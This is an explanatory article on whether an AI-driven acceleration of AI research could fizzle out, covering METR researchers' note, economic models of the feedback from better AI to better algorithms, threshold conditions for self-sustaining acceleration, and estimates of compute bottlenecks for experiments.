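# Could an AI-driven acceleration fizzle out? METR researchers on data, compute and experiment bottlenecks

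## What does it mean for a burst of AI progress to fizzle out?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own systems to write code, run experiments and look for better ways to train the next system. If the next system does this work better than the last one, progress could feed on itself and speed up. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how far that could go. The speed-up might continue for years, or it might fizzle out, meaning that it dies down because it runs short of something AI cannot supply, such as computer chips.

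On 22 July 2026, METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham that gives six reasons why an acceleration could fizzle out. Four are bottlenecks: data, computation for training models, computation for running them, and experiments. A bottleneck is an input so hard to replace that its scarcity limits output however plentiful the other inputs are. The other two reasons are that AI might help to improve only some of the algorithms that go into a model, and that it might get better at AI research while hardly improving at anything else. Whitfill and Cunningham do not find the evidence for any of the six overwhelming, and they write that "we cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

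Saying that something cannot be ruled out is a much weaker claim than forecasting it, and this claim was made by two METR researchers rather than by METR itself. METR's notes get less review than its research posts and do not necessarily reflect the organisation's view. In its index to the *Notes* series, METR describes them as "rough/unpolished research updates and speculation".

The note has a longer paper behind it, written with seven more economists from Stanford, MIT, Yale and elsewhere. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the feedback from better AI to better AI research, collects the existing estimates of its strength, and lists the figures that AI companies could publish to improve those estimates. The rough calibration in the 15 September 2026 version puts the feedback below the strength needed to sustain an acceleration,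 though rising. This is consistent with the note, which doesn't rule out a future acceleration, because the calibration describes the present. The paper also includes human labour, a bottleneck missing from the note's list. Human labour could hold research back if AI agents can do only some parts of the job and lack, for instance, the taste to pick good problems.

### The quantities involved

Better algorithms reduce the amount of computation, or training compute, needed to train a model to a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency (A) as the inverse of that amount, so A doubles when the compute needed halves. Their example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026 a developer could match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text with 1/700 of the training compute, so on this measure A rose 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold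 a year. They add that a fuller measure would also count what models can do beyond predicting text.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) gives the example that one arithmetic operation on a chip with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. Making algorithms ten times as efficient therefore increases effective compute as much as training with ten times the compute.

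A model's capabilities (C), meaning what it can do, are harder to measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, so that models can be compared even after the older tests have become too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI stresses that the scale is arbitrary. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful.

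METR measures progress by time horizon. It times people on software tasks, has a model attempt each task several times, and estimates the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a person takes, as Epoch AI explains in *METR Time Horizons*, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report time horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. When ECI launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

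METR's estimates are least certain for the longest time horizons. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, but by the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the strongest models could do nearly all of the larger set too. This uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether progress is accelerating, because a change in the rate of progress is harder to detect than an improvement in capability.

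An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that a 1% change in one input causes while the other inputs stay the same. If a company hires 10% more researchers and then finds 5% more improvements a month, the elasticity of improvements to researchers is about one half. In the economists' models, a bottleneck appears as a fall in this elasticity. For example, the next 10% increase in researchers may add only 2% more improvements because the recruits have to wait for the same chips, which lowers the elasticity to about a fifth.

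Those chips supply three kinds of compute. Training compute goes to the runs that produce a finished model. Experimental compute goes to testing research ideas beforehand, for example by training a hundred small models to see whether a new method works. Inference compute goes to running finished models, in this context mainly as AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments took the rest. They found no data on the share that goes to running AI researchers.

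### Four courses an acceleration could take

Suppose AI assistance shortens the time algorithmic efficiency takes to double from eighteen months to twelve. If the number of staff and chips then stays fixed, any further change of pace has to come from the AI itself. The invented figures below show the difference between four outcomes that people often confuse.

| Outcome | Months for each further doubling of algorithmic efficiency |
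|---|---|
| Fizzle | 12, 16, 21, 28, … |
| Growth spurt | 12, 9, 7, 15, 40, … |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 12, 6, 4, 3, … |
| Intelligence explosion | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1, … |

Better algorithms make more capable models, which find further improvements. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. In a fizzle, the loop still runs, but the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster than the AI's ability to find them, so the growth rate falls.

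A burst of AI progress looks at first like a sustained acceleration. It ends when the part of the work that AI was speeding up stops mattering or reaches its limit. The paper gives the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If they already run at 50% of the possible efficiency, no researcher, human or AI, can make them more than twice as efficient. The burst fizzles out unless AI also starts to speed up the other parts of the work.

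Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress keeps getting faster without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as something more extreme, in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. In the last row of the table, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 48 months. In the row above, the doublings also get shorter, but too slowly for their total time to be finite, so efficiency eventually passes every finite level without ever becoming infinite. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026) shows that this intermediate kind of growth exists and that the usual equations leave it out.

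The intermediate kind is not reassuring, because after 48 months that row has had about thirty doublings, a billionfold gain. It is even ahead of the explosive row over the first few doublings, so early data could easily mislead anyone trying to tell the two apart. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The equations stop describing reality at some point, perhaps because capabilities approach a limit, or because each cycle of the feedback loop has a minimum duration. Every acceleration therefore ends, and the disagreement about a fizzle is over how soon and at what level.

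### Why a fizzle is not a halt

In the first row of the table, algorithmic efficiency doubles four times in six and a half years even though staff and chips are held fixed. In reality, both are growing. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. When an acceleration fizzles, progress slows towards the pace that this growth can support.

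A burst of AI progress can leave a lasting gain even after it fizzles out. Suppose that in the long run each doubling of research effort doubles algorithmic efficiency, and that both triple every year. A new AI tool then gives research effort a one-time doubling on top of that growth. Progress speeds up, but the easier discoveries run out sooner, and the pace gradually returns to a tripling each year. Efficiency remains twice as high as it would have been, which keeps the field seven or eight months ahead of its old schedule. If each better model also adds a little more help, the steady pace can remain faster than humans alone would manage, even when the feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration.

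In a halt, AI progress would lose its earlier speed as well as the extra speed lost in a fizzle. A halt would generally need a different cause, though one of Whitfill and Cunningham's six bottlenecks could cause both. Favaro and Clark describe a future in which the trend stalls because returns to scale diminish or the supply of chips and electricity runs out. They include it "for completeness" and do not think it likely. Whitfill and Cunningham likewise treat a slowdown in the growth of training compute separately.

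### The trouble with "recursive self-improvement"

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" dominates public discussion of AI-driven acceleration. It is in the title of the economists' paper, but Whitfill and Cunningham decline to use it as a technical term. They write that everyone agrees it involves feedback from what models can do to how models improve, but people disagree about how much feedback it takes.

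Ord's very broad definition includes cases where humans still do almost all of the work, and explicitly includes those where the gains quickly fizzle out. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, uses a much stricter definition in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He requires that the loop be closed, that each model bring bigger improvements than the last, and that the process not lose efficiency as it runs. He expects losses at every stage, so he predicts progress closer to linear than exponential. Favaro and Clark require an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people.

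If AI replaced every human researcher at a company and progress still slowed down, that would count as recursive self-improvement under Ord's definition and under Favaro and Clark's, but not under Lambert's. Cunningham (2026) notes in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Clark has since used the term in two senses, a "maximalist" one in which AI designs its successor and a "prosaic" one in which the laboratories' productivity compounds. The confusion could spread to lawmakers, since Anthropic planned to discuss the subject with them, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Whitfill and Cunningham instead ask how strong the feedback is and whether it is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, which researchers could measure.

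### From Good to Davidson

The idea that automation alone would be enough goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. He argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, would also design better machines than humans could. An intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow, he wrote. Cunningham and colleagues reply that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

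The philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise in 2010 and called it the proportionality thesis. Under this thesis, increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis fails, the acceleration fizzles out. Economists had meanwhile developed models that apply to the same problem. In a model Charles Jones published in 1995, the growth of ideas depends on the number of researchers and on how hard the next idea is to find. Cunningham quotes later work by Charles Jones, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones that distinguishes growth rates that rise without bound from output that becomes infinite by a certain date.

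Davidson's 2023 model quantified the feedback by estimating how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson guessed that the second kind would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to train. In the best-guess scenario, the transition takes about twelve years if it is driven by rising human investment alone. It takes about five years if AI also helps to improve software and chips and to raise the budget for training, and the median across a wide range of assumptions is three years. The simulation accounts for diminishing returns and for tasks that AI cannot yet perform, but it does not model data, so its estimates exclude any slowdown from a data bottleneck.

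## When does the feedback from better AI to better research sustain itself?

Chalmers's proportionality thesis does not specify how strong the feedback has to be to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues answer this with an inequality, which they build from Charles Jones's 1995 model.

### Jones's model of research

In Jones's model, the rate of improvement depends on the amount of research labour (L) and on the level the technology has already reached, which here is algorithmic efficiency (A). The symbol for the rate of improvement is Ȧ, the amount by which A rises in, say, a month. Economists often write the model as

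Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Both exponents are elasticities. If λ (lambda) is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of improvement. If λ is 0.5, doubling it multiplies the rate by only about 1.4, perhaps because people duplicate each other's work.

The exponent on A measures how past progress affects new progress. Better algorithms can make the next improvement easier to find, for instance by making experiments cheaper. They can also make it harder, because researchers have already used the easy ideas. Either way, A affects its own rate of change, even before AI does any of the research. Cunningham and colleagues call this the self-feedback loop.

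With a fixed number of researchers, growth accelerates only if the self-feedback elasticity is above 1. If the elasticity is between 0 and 1, past progress helps researchers add more to A, but the additions grow more slowly than A itself, so the percentage growth rate falls. Suppose A is 100 and a team adds 10 a month, which is 10% growth. When A reaches 200, the team has to add 20 a month to keep growth at 10%, and it does so only if the elasticity is 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, it adds about 14, and growth falls to 7%.

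Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists, and conclude that the elasticity is "well below 1" in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find, meaning that steady growth takes more and more research effort. For example, if the elasticity is 0.4 and λ is 1, an industry that has become ten times as productive needs four times as many researchers to keep its old growth rate. Estimates for software and AI algorithms are also below 1 if they count only this loop.

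### Adding AI to the research team

Cunningham and colleagues next add the capabilities of AI models (C). Capabilities depend on algorithmic efficiency and training compute, and they contribute to improvements alongside human labour. A better algorithm now affects later improvements both directly (self-feedback) and by making models more capable (the core feedback loop).

The strength of a loop with several steps is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose that 1% more efficiency raises capabilities by 0.6%, and that 1% more capabilities raises the rate of improvement by 0.5%. The core loop then has a strength of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If self-feedback contributes 0.4, the total elasticity is 0.7, so making algorithms 1% more efficient raises the rate of improvement by 0.7%. Progress in algorithmic efficiency accelerates by itself if

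self-feedback + (elasticity of improvements to capabilities × elasticity of capabilities to efficiency) > 1

while staff, chips and other outside inputs stay the same. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the core loop has to add. If self-feedback is 0.4, the core loop must be stronger than 0.6.

Scales for capabilities are arbitrary, but the choice of scale does not affect the product of the two elasticities. On a scale where every percentage change in capabilities is twice as large, the elasticity of capabilities to efficiency doubles and the elasticity of improvements to capabilities halves. Researchers can therefore use the Epoch Capabilities Index without knowing how much capability a point on it represents, provided they use it for both elasticities.

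The inequality is about efficiency, and faster gains in efficiency don't guarantee faster gains in capabilities. If capabilities had a hard ceiling, algorithms could improve faster and faster while each gain in efficiency added less to what models can do. Cunningham and colleagues also extend the model with loops in which revenue from better AI pays for more chips and data, but they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

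### Three regimes

The growth rate is the rate of improvement divided by A, so if the total elasticity is E, the growth rate is proportional to A^(E−1). The table shows the results when outside inputs are fixed and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| Total elasticity | Growth rate after a tenfold rise in A | Growth rate after a hundredfold rise in A | Months for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
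| 0.7 | 0.5 times the original | 0.25 times | 12, 15, 18, 22, … |
| 1.0 | unchanged | unchanged | 12, 12, 12, 12, … |
| 1.2 | 1.6 times the original | 2.5 times | 12, 10, 9, 8, … |

Progress fizzles out at 0.7, although algorithms keep improving forever, and is exponential at exactly 1. A value of exactly 1 seems unlikely to arise by chance, but Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a way it could happen. People might slow AI development down whenever it seemed too fast and lift the restrictions whenever it seemed too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic.

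At an elasticity of 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If the elasticity stayed at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years, so this would be an intelligence explosion in the economists' sense. Ord describes a milder acceleration, with doublings that take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months. This requires an elasticity that falls towards 1 without reaching it. In his example, it is about 1.14 after ten doublings and 1.05 after thirty.

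### Why full automation is not enough

Good's intelligence explosion does not follow from the inequality, even if AI does all of the research. In a toy model from Forethought, a single AI researcher works without humans and writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling requires six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that requires eighteen, the four researchers need four and a half months. Progress then slows because the number of papers needed triples each time, while the workforce only doubles.

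Now suppose that the number of papers needed grows by only half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5. Ideas are still getting harder to find, but the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then 1.1, and infinitely many fit into eight months. In the toy model, doublings speed up if the number of papers needed grows by less than the workforce does each time, and slow down if it grows by more.

Forethought measures this with r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It is about 0.6 in the fizzling example and 1.7 in the explosive one. The threshold is 1 for both r and the total elasticity, but their scales otherwise differ. Under full automation, with research effort doubling whenever software does, r equals the core loop in the inequality above divided by one minus self-feedback. If λ is 1, an r of 0.7 corresponds to a total elasticity of about 0.57.

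Feedback without acceleration is common outside AI too, but in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give human population as an example of feedback that stayed above the threshold for a long time. More people could farm more land and invent better farming methods, which fed still more people. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. If doubling the inputs had produced less than twice the output, the loop would have kept running, but each doubling would have taken longer than the last.

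Full automation isn't necessary for acceleration either, because the inequality has no term for the share of work that people do. If humans remained in charge of research but each better model made them much more productive, the total elasticity could exceed 1. In practice, the acceleration would be harder to sustain because human attention is limited, and that limit matters more as AI does more of the other work.

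### Burtsev's reproduction number

A rival form of the threshold comes from Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. It resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is above 1 if each infected person infects more than one other. Burtsev asks whether a small improvement in AI's research ability leads to a larger or smaller improvement in the next development cycle. The "recursive reproduction number" is

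R = (potential gain × share that gets through) ÷ hardening

The potential gain is the amount by which better AI could raise later research productivity. Only a share of this gain reaches the next system, because some of the AI's results fail evaluation or never make it into a new model. Hardening is the rate at which further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, improvements grow from cycle to cycle.

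Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues' condition is closely related. The two thresholds are the same if Burtsev's measure of capability is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency. The product in the numerator is then the core loop, and hardening is one minus self-feedback. With the earlier figures of 0.3 for the core loop and 0.4 for self-feedback, R is 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5 and the total elasticity is 0.7, both below the threshold. A core loop of 0.8 would raise R to 1.33 and the total elasticity to 1.2, both above it.

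The main difference is that Burtsev includes a delay. In the economists' basic model, better algorithms make AI researchers more productive immediately, but in practice a company first has to train, test and deploy the next model. Burtsev shows that however much research the company does in the meantime, an extra gain can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle. If R is 1.33 and a cycle lasts six months, the gain can grow by at most a third in that time, which is significant but not an overnight explosion. To go faster, the company would have to shorten the cycle or raise R.

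Doing more research does not by itself raise R in Burtsev's minimal model. Doubling baseline productivity speeds up both the discovery of improvements and the exhaustion of easy ideas. AI progress can therefore be very fast below the threshold, and a system that has just crossed it may not look unusual.

Burtsev also allows improvements to spread between companies, for instance through shared tools or staff who change employer. Suppose an improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 times as much further improvement at the same company and 0.4 times as much at the other. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but the two together could, because their combined reproduction number is 1.1. Estimates of the feedback inside a single company could therefore miss a self-sustaining acceleration.

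### A loop can weaken as it runs

The calculations so far assume constant elasticities, but Cunningham and colleagues don't expect them to stay constant, because any of the bottlenecks can lower them. Suppose self-feedback is 0.4, the elasticity of capabilities to efficiency is 0.8, and the elasticity of improvements to capabilities is 1. The total is 1.2, so progress accelerates. Eventually the AI researchers can propose far more experiments than the available chips can run. Making them 1% more capable now raises the rate of improvement by only 0.5%. The core loop drops from 0.8 to 0.4 and the total from 1.2 to 0.8. Progress may still be faster than before the acceleration began, but it is now slowing down.

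Shortages of human labour, experimental compute or inference compute weaken the link from capabilities to improvements. A shortage of training compute or data weakens the other link in the core loop, from efficiency to capabilities. The total elasticity can also fall when AI speeds up only some of the algorithms a model needs.

Elasticities can rise too. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 increased research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when models were of little use to researchers. A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself today might therefore cross the threshold later, then drop below it again.

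In a simple example of such a temporary crossing, the total elasticity starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.1 with every tenfold rise in algorithmic efficiency. It reaches 1 when algorithms are 100 times as efficient as at the start. Growth peaks there, at 1.6 times its original rate, then slows, returning to that original rate when algorithms are 10,000 times as efficient. If efficiency was tripling every year at the start, the 10,000-fold gain takes a little over six years, compared with more than eight without any acceleration. Crossing the threshold by a small margin is therefore not very dramatic, but crossing it by a large margin, or for much longer, would be.

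Davidson and colleagues describe the acceleration as one part of an S-shaped curve, since every acceleration ends eventually. Burtsev models the end by assuming a limit to what a given research approach can achieve. In the reference scenario, hardening is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the limit and 10 four fifths of the way there. If the realised gain from better AI stayed at 5 throughout, R would fall from 2.5 to 1.25 and then to 0.5, passing 1 three fifths of the way to the limit. A new approach could raise the limit and restart the acceleration.

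### How a fizzle can follow a large jump

The total elasticity determines whether progress speeds up or slows down from its current pace, but not how fast that pace is. In Jones's equation, a sudden increase in research labour makes improvements come faster at once, without changing either exponent. Full automation could cause such an increase. Forethought points out that training a leading model takes so much more compute than running it that the same chips could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies. But the gain might be modest at first. If the AI had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

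Forethought roughly guesses that the time software takes to double might fall from about six months to one or two. Suppose it falls to one month, with r at 0.7 and the number of chips fixed. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, so the first five take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress fizzles from the first day, but software still becomes about thirty times as good in ten months. Forethought very roughly compares that to a year of today's progress from all sources, including better and more numerous chips. In the second year, software improves only fourfold.

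A technical note on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, estimates a much larger jump with the same r of 0.7. Marlow reports in *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* that the note finds 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation, assuming that compute does not grow and using its author's median estimates for everything else. Forethought counts a tenfold rise in effective compute as one year of progress because that is roughly the recent pace. At that rate, 3.5 years would be a 3,000-fold gain in software efficiency on the same chips.

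The gap between the two results shows how much depends on assumptions other than r. The most obvious is the pace immediately after automation. In the one-month example, if the first doubling took fifteen days instead, the first year's gain would rise from about 47-fold to almost 190-fold. The result also depends on λ. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 0.7, extra researchers help less, but the difficulty of finding improvements also grows more slowly. Each doubling then takes 16% longer than the last, rather than 35% longer, and the first year brings about a 155-fold gain.

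The jump would be smaller if automation came gradually. If AI did half of the research in the years before full automation, it would already have found many of the easier improvements. The final step would also add less, because progress would already be faster than with humans alone. The 3.5 years are best read as an illustration that a large jump is possible with r below 1, since the size of the jump depends on parameters that nobody has measured for fully automated research.

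If the supply of chips keeps growing, some of the extra speed lasts. Automation speeds up progress even without a software intelligence explosion, a point Davidson credits to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* estimates by how much. Growth in compute improves the AIs that do research, and the feedback loop then amplifies the gain. If each round of feedback is 0.7 times as large as the one before, an initial gain of 1% leads to further gains of 0.7%, 0.49% and so on. Including the initial 1%, the gains add up to about 3.3%, so the loop multiplies the pace of progress by 3.3 without making it accelerate indefinitely. The multiplier would be 2 if the ratio were 0.5, and 10 if it were 0.9.

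Davidson's calculation also includes faster growth in the research workforce. Companies can now expand that workforce only as fast as they can hire people. After automation, it would grow with the supply of compute, and more compute would also make each AI researcher better. Davidson's quick best guess is that the two effects together would make software progress 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress and growing compute for the other half, overall AI progress would be about 2.1 times as fast. That pace would last only while compute kept growing at its usual rate.

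## Could a shortage of compute for experiments stop the acceleration?

More AI researchers speed up progress only if a company can find out which of their ideas work, and that usually takes an experiment. A researcher who thinks of a better way to connect a model's layers can't prove on paper that it will help. If a company had a million AI researchers but no extra chips for experiments, most of their ideas would have to wait to be tested.

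The researchers could use the wait to plan better experiments, but only until the plans were as good as they could be. From then on, the company would learn from a fixed number of experiments a month while ideas kept getting harder to find, so progress would slow however clever the researchers were.

Suppose a team spends a week thinking about each experiment and then a week waiting for the result, which it needs before it can plan the next one. If AI cuts the thinking time to zero, the team still waits a week for each result, so it gets through experiments only twice as fast.

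### The ceiling on research effort

Economists describe limits like this with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula. Here it combines experimental compute (E) and research labour (L), whether human or AI, into a single quantity, research effort (R):

R = [α × E^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. The weight α (alpha) measures how important compute is. If today's compute and labour are both set to 1, research effort is also 1, and a weight of one half means that 1% more of either input raises research effort by 0.5%.

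With equal weights and a σ of 0.8, ρ is −0.25. If labour grows without limit while compute stays fixed, the labour term shrinks towards zero and the bracket towards 0.5. Research effort then approaches a ceiling of 0.5^(−4), or 16 times today's level, however many AI researchers are added. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) for any σ below 1, and there is no ceiling if σ is 1 or more. The team that waits a week for each result corresponds to a σ of 0.5 and a ceiling of twice today's level.

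| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1,000,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1.0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

With ten times the labour, research effort is almost the same whether the parameter is 0.8, 0.9 or 1. It grows 2.7-fold at 0.8 and 3.2-fold at 1, a difference a company would struggle to detect in its own records. Yet at 0.8 research effort can never grow more than 16-fold, while at 1 it has no ceiling. The argument over experiments is hard to settle because these values give similar results until AI labour has grown enormously.

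The ceiling also depends on the weights. At a σ of 0.8, it drops from 16 to about 3 if compute has three quarters of the weight, and rises to 256 if compute has one quarter.

A feedback loop can weaken long before research effort gets near the ceiling. Suppose AI does all the research, its workforce grows in step with algorithmic efficiency, self-feedback is 0.6, and σ is 0.8 with equal weights. At first, 1% more AI labour raises research effort by 0.5%. If the rate of improvement rises in proportion to research effort, the total elasticity is 1.1 and progress accelerates. Once the workforce has grown fivefold, 1% more labour raises research effort by only 0.4%, which brings the total elasticity down to 1. Research effort has only doubled by then, but growth slows from that point on.

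The ceiling on research effort rises in proportion to experimental compute, so if a company triples its chips for experiments every year, the ceiling also triples every year.

### What AI companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies from how those companies respond to prices. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers. The more easily compute can replace labour, the more companies should have increased their compute per employee in response. When the price of labour rises by 1% relative to compute, a cost-minimising company raises its compute per employee by σ%.

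Their data consist of 27 annual observations, covering DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, and Anthropic and DeepSeek for a few years up to 2024. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook and include staff who do no research. Wages come from financial statements where available, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Whitfill and Wu priced compute at the cost of renting the chips each company was probably using. They assumed that AI did none of the research before 2025.

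They had no direct data on experimental compute. The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so they applied that ratio to every company and every year. They call this their coarsest variable.

They estimate a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when compute is measured as raw calculations, which would make a compute bottleneck very unlikely. If labour and compute are weighted equally, a thousandfold increase in labour would raise research effort about 330-fold on the same chips.

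They then measured compute as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. With this measure, the estimate is −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments grows with them.

An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company with a constant staff buys a hundred times as much of it. A tenfold change in price has led to a hundredfold change in the ratio of compute to staff, so σ is 2. But suppose the company's largest models have also become a hundred times bigger, so each near-frontier experiment costs ten times as much relative to a salary. The company can run only as many of these experiments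 per employee as before. The ratio of experiments to staff hasn't changed despite the tenfold change in their relative price, so σ is 0.

The difference determines whether an intelligence explosion is possible in Whitfill and Wu's model, which holds the number of chips fixed after AI has replaced human researchers. Suppose self-feedback is 0.4 and the rate of improvement is proportional to research effort. If σ is above 1, the total elasticity approaches 1.4, well above the threshold of 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, the total is 0.9, just below the threshold. If σ is below 1, the contribution of AI labour eventually vanishes and only the 0.4 remains. An explosion would then need self-feedback above 1, in which case a fixed number of human researchers could have caused it without any AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

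### Why the estimate is inconclusive

Each way of measuring compute has something in its favor. Adding the size of the largest models to the calculation lowered the estimate of σ from 2.58 to about zero. If raw compute were the right measure, the estimate should not have changed. The raw-compute estimate, however, rests on better data.

The assumed ratio of research to training compute is a particular problem for the estimate based on near-frontier experiments. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of such experiments stays constant, whatever really happened. The same training figures also appear on both sides of the equation. The estimate is therefore in effect a test of whether companies with a given amount of training compute employed fewer people when people became relatively more expensive. The companies did not employ fewer people, but young companies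 that have just raised billions of dollars have many reasons to hire.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation in several ways. For DeepMind alone, which has the best wage data, the estimates were 2.30 with raw compute and −0.01 with near-frontier experiments. For the years from 2020, they were 1.49 and −0.77. Whitfill and Wu describe all the results as qualitatively similar, but a different method of calculating compute prices reduced the raw-compute estimate to 0.89, which is below 1 and implies a ceiling of roughly 300. The standard error was 0.10, so the true value could easily be above 1.

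They also warn that four companies over a few years are a small sample, that most of the variation comes from the companies training ever larger models, and that prices and purchases may influence each other. The formula treats all researchers as equally good. In a 2026 paper to which Whitfill and Wu both contributed, Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive and propose experiments that would vary staff and compute directly.

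### Could AI get more out of each experiment?

Before Whitfill and Wu's paper, the debate relied on estimates from other industries. Epoch AI took a σ of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing and concluded that a software-only acceleration would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, that this figure implies a maximum speed of about six times today's. Other estimates Davidson received would put the maximum anywhere between 2 and 100 times today's speed.

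Davidson doubts that any of these numbers apply to AI research. The studies typically compare factories whose ratio of labour to capital differs by a factor of about two, whereas AI labour could grow by a factor of thousands or millions. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster at thinking. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the company's best.

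Economists tend to estimate a higher σ over longer periods, perhaps because companies eventually find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A factory may need decades to do this, but Davidson suggests that AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise their work within days or weeks.

AI researchers could test more ideas on small models, choose experiments more carefully, and stop a run as soon as its outcome was clear. They could also work on things that need few large experiments, such as the software tools that help a finished model carry out a task. Davidson points out that AI research needs only one of these routes to work, while the CES formula assumes that a shortage of either input limits overall progress.

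The most important objection is that better algorithms let a company do more research with the same chips. If a training method becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. It can also run more AI researchers. If the number of experiments and the number of AI researchers both double, research effort doubles whatever σ is, and a fixed number of chips doesn't cap it. But some of this gain may already be part of the self-feedback that economists estimate from past progress, so adding it separately could count it twice.

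A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest models. Better algorithms don't let a company run more of these if it also uses the efficiency gain to make its largest models more capable. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, even though the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years ago because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of AI chips. This is some evidence against the sceptic, but a single company's progress depends on its own experiments. A company that spends a hundred times as much on each model may also spend a hundred times as much on testing, and so run as many near-frontier experiments as before.

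Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher, separately argues against a low σ. Experimental compute grew about 100-million-fold in the thirteen years after 2012, while research labour grew only 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were poor substitutes, companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as chips became more plentiful relative to people. Davidson found this convincing for raw compute but weaker for near-frontier experiments, whose number has changed much less.

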